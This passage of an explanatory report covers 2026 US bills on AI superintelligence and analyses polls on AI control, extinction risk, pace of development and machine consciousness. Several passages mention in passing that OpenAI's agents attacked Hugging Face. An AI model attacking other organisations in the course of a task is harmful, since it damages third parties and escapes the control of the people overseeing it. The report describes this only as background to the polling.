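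### The bills in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by early December. The Republican leadership in Congress preferred voluntary rules, and President Trump had told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Some Republicans disagreed, including Moran, a conservative from Texas. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending oversight bills.

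Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Casar thinks a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement might win some Republican votes. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to his existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

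## What opinion surveys show

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they support measures similar to those in several federal bills to keep AI under human control, but no such bill had become law by December 2026. Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, and very few rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. The percentages depend heavily on how questions are worded, so many comparisons between polls are misleading.

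### Human control

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 American adults on 24–27 September 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic's warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When they had to choose the greater concern, 52 percent picked people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent picked autonomous AI agents doing harm.

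The question behind the 33 percent figure made people choose between two fears they could hold at once, so the figure doesn't measure how many Americans fear autonomous AI. CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

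An AP-NORC poll published in October asked how important various goals should be for the government. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about 80 percent of respondents called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. That goal is easy to endorse, like the "careful management" of robots that 88 percent of Europeans supported in 2017, so the comparison with other goals is more informative. About as many respondents said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said it of technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

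Many people who want human control may simply want a person to make important decisions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own about hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 62 percent of respondents in an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. That loss resembles the slow, "passive" loss of control that the International AI Safety Report sets aside, and a kill switch would not prevent it.

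Economic fears often rank above fears of losing control of AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* found that voters who had to choose leaned towards worrying about economic disruption over loss of human control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the AP-NORC story, was most concerned about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *The Terminator* and said, "People relate to that".

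Opinion varies a lot between countries, so American figures are a poor guide to what the world thinks. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

### How fast is too fast?

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, months before the attack on Hugging Face. The full report is *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

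| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The "too fast" figures can't establish whether worry changed between February and October, because nobody knows what the people who told Pew they were not sure would have said if they had had to choose. The figures as reported suggest no change. But leaving out the unsure people raises Pew's "too fast" share to 63 out of 84, or 75 percent, and worry then seems to have fallen by about ten points since.

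Even small changes in wording may affect survey results. In a poll on 9–11 May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of respondents thought AI was advancing too fast. About three weeks later, 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents gave that answer to a similar question, so the overall figure must have been lower. Opinion probably did not shift that much in three weeks.

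The remedy people prefer depends even more on the options a poll offers. Quinnipiac offered four in September, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News and YouGov found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely. In a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, 48 percent chose pausing development to reduce the risks and 31 percent chose carrying on, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). That poll did not offer a slowdown as an option. A campaigner could claim 30, 48 or 77 percent support for restraint using polls from the same month.

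The polls agree much more closely on priorities. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81 percent considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14 percent took the opposite view. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 73 percent prioritized safe development over leading the world, while 23 percent favored leading. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, even though the alternative mentioned staying ahead of China.

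Most people in the CBS poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but they still wanted to slow its development. Robert S. Lee's 1963 survey found a similar mixture of enthusiasm and unease. The University of Wisconsin-Madison (2026) found that 59.4 percent expected AI to cross boundaries it should not cross, but 49.5 percent disagreed that creating AI was wrong regardless of the benefits.

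### From 54 to 73 percent

In May 2023 another Quinnipiac poll, of 1,819 adults, found that 54 percent thought AI would threaten humanity, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). In September 2026 the same pollster reported that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival. The 19-point difference does not necessarily mean that fear of AI rose, because people can be concerned about a threat without expecting it.

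The two questions measure different things. In 2023 people predicted whether AI would threaten or help humanity, and 31 percent chose "help". In 2026 they rated their concern about something that could happen. Someone who thinks AI will probably cure diseases but has a one in ten chance of ending in disaster would reasonably answer "help" to the first question and "somewhat concerned" to the second. That person would add to the apparent rise in fear without having changed their mind.

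Comparing the 54 percent with the 38 percent who were "very concerned" in 2026 would be just as wrong, so the 16-point difference does not show that fear had fallen.

The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* reports a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent saw AI as a threat to humanity's future, 7 points more than Quinnipiac found that month. The gap shows how much wording can matter, since the Reuters/Ipsos question did not ask people to choose between a threat and a help.

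Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated a question from 2015 and found that 55 percent of Americans were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day put the human race's existence at risk, up from 44 percent. Because the question was repeated, this is good evidence that fear grew over those eight years, but the comparison ends just as ChatGPT was becoming popular.

The table lists the main 2026 questions on extinction. It includes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*, which Jain (2026) discusses in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

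| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| Politico, 13–15 September | The risk is significant, or destruction is almost certain | 37% |
| Politico, 13–15 September | The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Very concerned about human survival | 38% |
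| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | The risk of human extinction is high | 33% |

The autumn figures range from 17 to 73 percent, but in three of the four polls, between 33 and 38 percent of respondents gave an answer that implies serious fear. Roughly a third of Americans seem to take extinction by AI seriously, and another third or so are uneasy about it. In *The Argument*'s poll, only 27 percent called extinction likely, but that was before the September alarm, and a person can consider a risk high without thinking the outcome likely.

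Extinction was also the least common fear that ABC reported. Far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73 percent) or eliminating many jobs (65 percent). Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments likewise thought immediate harm was more likely than existential harm.

### What changed between March and September

Congress became much more alarmed about AI in September 2026, but the public's general view hardly changed. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether, in people's day-to-day lives, "AI will do more good than harm or do more harm than good". In the March release of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55 percent of the 1,397 adults interviewed expected more harm. In September, 53 percent did.

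A fall of 2 points is too small to show whether opinion became slightly better, became slightly worse or stayed the same. The margins of error were 3.3 points in March and 3.5 in September, so the margin for the difference between the two separate polls is √(3.3² + 3.5²), or about 4.8 points.

The larger shift toward negative views of AI among Americans came well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A table of trends from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that in April 2025 only 44 percent expected AI to do more harm than good. Over the next eleven months, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent.

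| Repeated question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 |
| The same question (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |

The figure was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. But if the August and September polls were about the same size, the margin of error for the difference between them is close to 4 points, so the rise may be due to chance.

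These two Quinnipiac polls can't be used to measure whether fear for human survival grew. In March, people rated their concern about AI in general, and 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned. It would be a mistake to compare that figure with September's 73 percent and conclude that concern had fallen.

People seem to have changed their minds more about local data centres than about AI itself. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. The summer survey's margin of error was about 3.5 points, so the increase is almost certainly real (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). Over the same period, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country stayed at 39 percent. Quinnipiac also found that opposition to a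 local data centre grew, from 65 percent in March to nearly three-quarters in September, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. The increase since 2025 returned the share almost to its 2023 level.

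Gallup's 39 percent is also much lower than Quinnipiac's 53 or 55 percent, mostly because Gallup let people answer that AI does equal harm and good, which 52 percent did in 2026. Pew offered a similar option and found that 40 percent expected a negative impact on society, whereas almost everyone in the ABC poll chose either "good" or "bad", and 57 percent chose "bad". Americans with mixed feelings about AI evidently lean towards the negative when a pollster makes them choose.

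### Beliefs about machine consciousness

Surveys of belief in machine consciousness are rarer, and the best-known ones date from 2023 and 2024. The Sentience Institute runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey and uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure. In 2023, about a fifth of respondents thought that some existing AI was sentient, and 69 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI.

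Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for subjective experience on a scale from 1 to 100. About two-thirds gave it more than the minimum, and people who used ChatGPT more often tended to rate it higher. The two-thirds includes anyone who chose 2 or higher, so the headline "two-thirds of people think ChatGPT is conscious" would overstate the result.

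Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Their term "subjective experience" covered both consciousness and sentience, so it included seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain. The median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was 5 percent among the public and 1 percent among researchers. For the chance that AI would have it by 2100, the medians were 60 and 70 percent.

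The three surveys' findings about current AI differ less than their headline numbers do. A median of 5 percent means that at least half of the public gave a figure above zero, which Colombatto and Fleming's method would count as attributing some possibility of experience to AI. Most Americans seem to think AI is probably not conscious now but are unwilling to rule it out.

| | AIMS (2023) | Colombatto and Fleming (2024) | Dreksler and colleagues (2025) |
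|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Sentience | Subjective experience in ChatGPT | Subjective experience, meaning perceiving and feeling |
| Current AI | About 20% said some AI was sentient | About 67% gave more than the minimum rating | The median estimate was a 5% chance |
| A ban | 69% in favour | – | 31% in favour, 41% against |

The surveys differ much more on a ban. This is partly because Dreksler and colleagues let people choose a neutral answer or "I don't know", and 28 percent did not take a side. But that cannot explain the whole difference, since 41 percent actively opposed a government ban, while only 31 percent of AIMS respondents failed to support one. The surrounding questions may also have affected the answers. Dreksler and colleagues showed each person a random half of 14 statements, which included milder measures, and 66 percent of the public agreed with immediate regulation.

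Another AIMS result suggests that respondents were rejecting strange technology in general. In a supplementary survey in 2023, 70 percent supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI, 71 percent supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans, and 72 percent supported a ban on robot-human hybrids. The institute did not define the last two terms, so a ban on AI-enhanced humans could cover people with hearing aids that use AI, though most respondents presumably did not have that in mind. Because support for the three bans was so similar, the 70 percent figure is weak evidence of a specific fear of sentient machines.

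For a legislator who wants to ban conscious AI, the 31 percent figure is more sobering than the 69 percent figure. Even so, 41 percent of the public in the same survey agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, and 31 percent disagreed. Some people apparently think creating a conscious machine is wrong but do not want the government to forbid it.

Fifty-nine percent of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and only 14 percent disagreed. This is the most important finding for the debate about control. Most people evidently connect machine experience with danger, which helps explain why a story about a "self-aware" model can sound like one about a model escaping.

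Most of the public also thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge or to write complex books, but most researchers did not. If people keep this belief as AI does more of this work, more of them may conclude that it is conscious.

In late 2024 the Sentience Institute, which runs AIMS, tested whether the choice of survey panel affects the results. It gave the same survey to 1,099 adults recruited through Ipsos and 1,510 recruited through Prolific, an online platform used in much of the research on digital minds. People who sign up for online studies may use AI more than other people do, and Colombatto and Fleming's result suggests that this would affect their answers.

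### Worries people raise themselves

People who tell a pollster they are concerned about extinction may not have thought about it before. In *The Argument*'s poll, 27 percent of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their top two issues. Twenty-five percent considered extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two.

About 2 percent of voters both expected AI to cause human extinction and ranked it among their top two issues. They make up roughly 7 percent of the 27 percent who expected extinction, barely more than the 6 percent of all voters who ranked AI that high. Believing that AI will probably end humanity therefore seemed to make almost no difference to how high people ranked it. Some may think a vote cannot affect the outcome, and others may not take their own answer very seriously.

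Pew came closer to measuring unprompted worry when it asked, "What technology comes to mind when you first think of AI?" About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Only 3 to 4 percent expressed a negative view of AI. Because Pew asked for a technology rather than a fear, the answers probably understate concern, but they suggest that most people first think of AI as a product they can use.

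About seven in ten people polled by Quinnipiac in September said they would prefer a candidate who supported stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU. The question did not require them to weigh AI against inflation, healthcare or war. In a real election, many of them would vote for a candidate who disagreed with them about AI but agreed with them about prices.

Even data centres were not a priority for most voters. In a *New York Times* and Siena University poll of 1,503 likely voters in early September, 61 percent opposed building data centres for AI, but TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) notes that economic and foreign policy mattered more to them. A local ballot measure lets voters reject a data centre without giving up anything else they want.

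*The Argument*'s poll predates the September alarm, so more people may now rank AI highly. Jain argues that public opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. The attack on Hugging Face was real, but most voters had probably never heard of the company, and the attack did not affect their lives.

### Polls by campaign groups

Campaign groups commission many of the polls on AI, and sometimes word the questions in ways that encourage a particular answer. In September 2025 the progressive group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether people could use AI in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63 percent said yes. That figure is surprisingly low, since the question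 included frightening examples and respondents only had to judge whether something could happen.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause. Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds also thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm "if it is developed without proper safeguards". That condition probably raised agreement, since many people would expect harm from other technologies that lacked safeguards.

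People can also agree with a survey statement partly out of habit. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 71 percent supported government regulation that slows AI development. When the Sentience Institute instead asked whether people opposed such regulation, 37 percent said they did. If the wording made no difference, at most 29 percent would have said so, so at least 8 percent seem to have agreed with whatever the question proposed.

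The AI Policy Institute, a group that wants stricter rules, tested some of these effects. AIPI (2026) found in June that 57 percent of voters supported a ban on local data centres, but only 38 percent did when the poll offered safety standards as an alternative. In the *New York Times* poll, 38 percent supported a total ban on building more data centres, while 56 percent favoured limits. The questions were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it makes the lower figure more believable.

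Independent polls sometimes find larger majorities for regulation than polls by campaign groups. In a poll by AIPI, a campaign group, 65 percent preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22 percent preferred voluntary review. Quinnipiac, which has no stake in the issue, found 86 percent in favour of requiring independent safety standards and 9 percent against. Quinnipiac's majority was probably larger because it asked whether people supported a rule, while AIPI made them choose between two options.

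The Future of Life Institute's polling differs most clearly from independent polls on support for a pause. The institute found support of just under two-thirds in 2025, while independent polls in September 2026 found 48 percent or less, even though the public had just heard much more alarming news. Politicians could use either kind of poll to learn whether voters support safety rules, but the independent polls are a better guide to whether voters would accept a pause.

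The two kinds of poll also give different results on age. AIPI found that concern rose from 41 percent among voters under 35 to 73 percent among those 65 and older. Gallup found that people under 30 were more likely than average to say AI does more harm than good, and AP-NORC also found more concern among the young. Quinnipiac found little difference in concern between most generations in March. The questions differed, so these results could all be accurate, but campaigners should be careful about claiming that either the young or the old are most worried about AI.

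### Does opinion move policy?

Political scientists have found evidence that public opinion influences policy and that politicians influence public opinion. In a 1983 study of American opinion since the 1930s, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found that when public opinion changed substantially and policy then changed too, policy moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. Martin Gilens and Page concluded in 2014 that ordinary Americans had little influence on policy independent of what the rich and organised interest groups wanted. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz argued that voters often choose a politician and then adopt that politician's views.

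The evidence that public opinion influences AI policy is still mostly circumstantial. Its influence has probably been greatest on data centres. Opposition to them rose by 12 points between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, while people protested in dozens of states, and New York and Texas paused permits for large ones. In November, voters sided against the industry in nearly all the local ballot measures. It is hard to say whether the change in opinion, the protests or the politicians' actions came first, but ballot measures let voters change the rules directly.

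Large majorities in opinion polls have had very little effect on federal safety rules. President Trump signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September, two days after Quinnipiac finished a poll in which 86 percent wanted requirements. The low priority voters give AI probably explains much of this. A member of Congress risks little by ignoring 86 percent of the public if almost none of them will change their vote over the issue, whereas AI companies and their investors follow every clause closely.

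Some evidence also suggests that politics affects opinion. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2026. Among Democrats, it rose by 20 points to 74 percent. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between those years, and many people were apparently judging who was in charge rather than the government's knowledge of AI.

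Opinion on the pace of AI may also be becoming more partisan. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, Democrats were only 5 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. Between the two polls, President Trump had come out against a slowdown and several leading Democrats had called for one. The change is consistent with voters following their leaders. But the two pollsters worded the question differently, so the change may be smaller than it looks, as with Quinnipiac's 54 and 73 percent.

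Party leaders may still have less influence over opinion on AI than on older issues. AP-NORC found that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better at handling it. More than half of Americans therefore prefer neither party on AI, so events, news coverage and personal experience may change their minds more easily.
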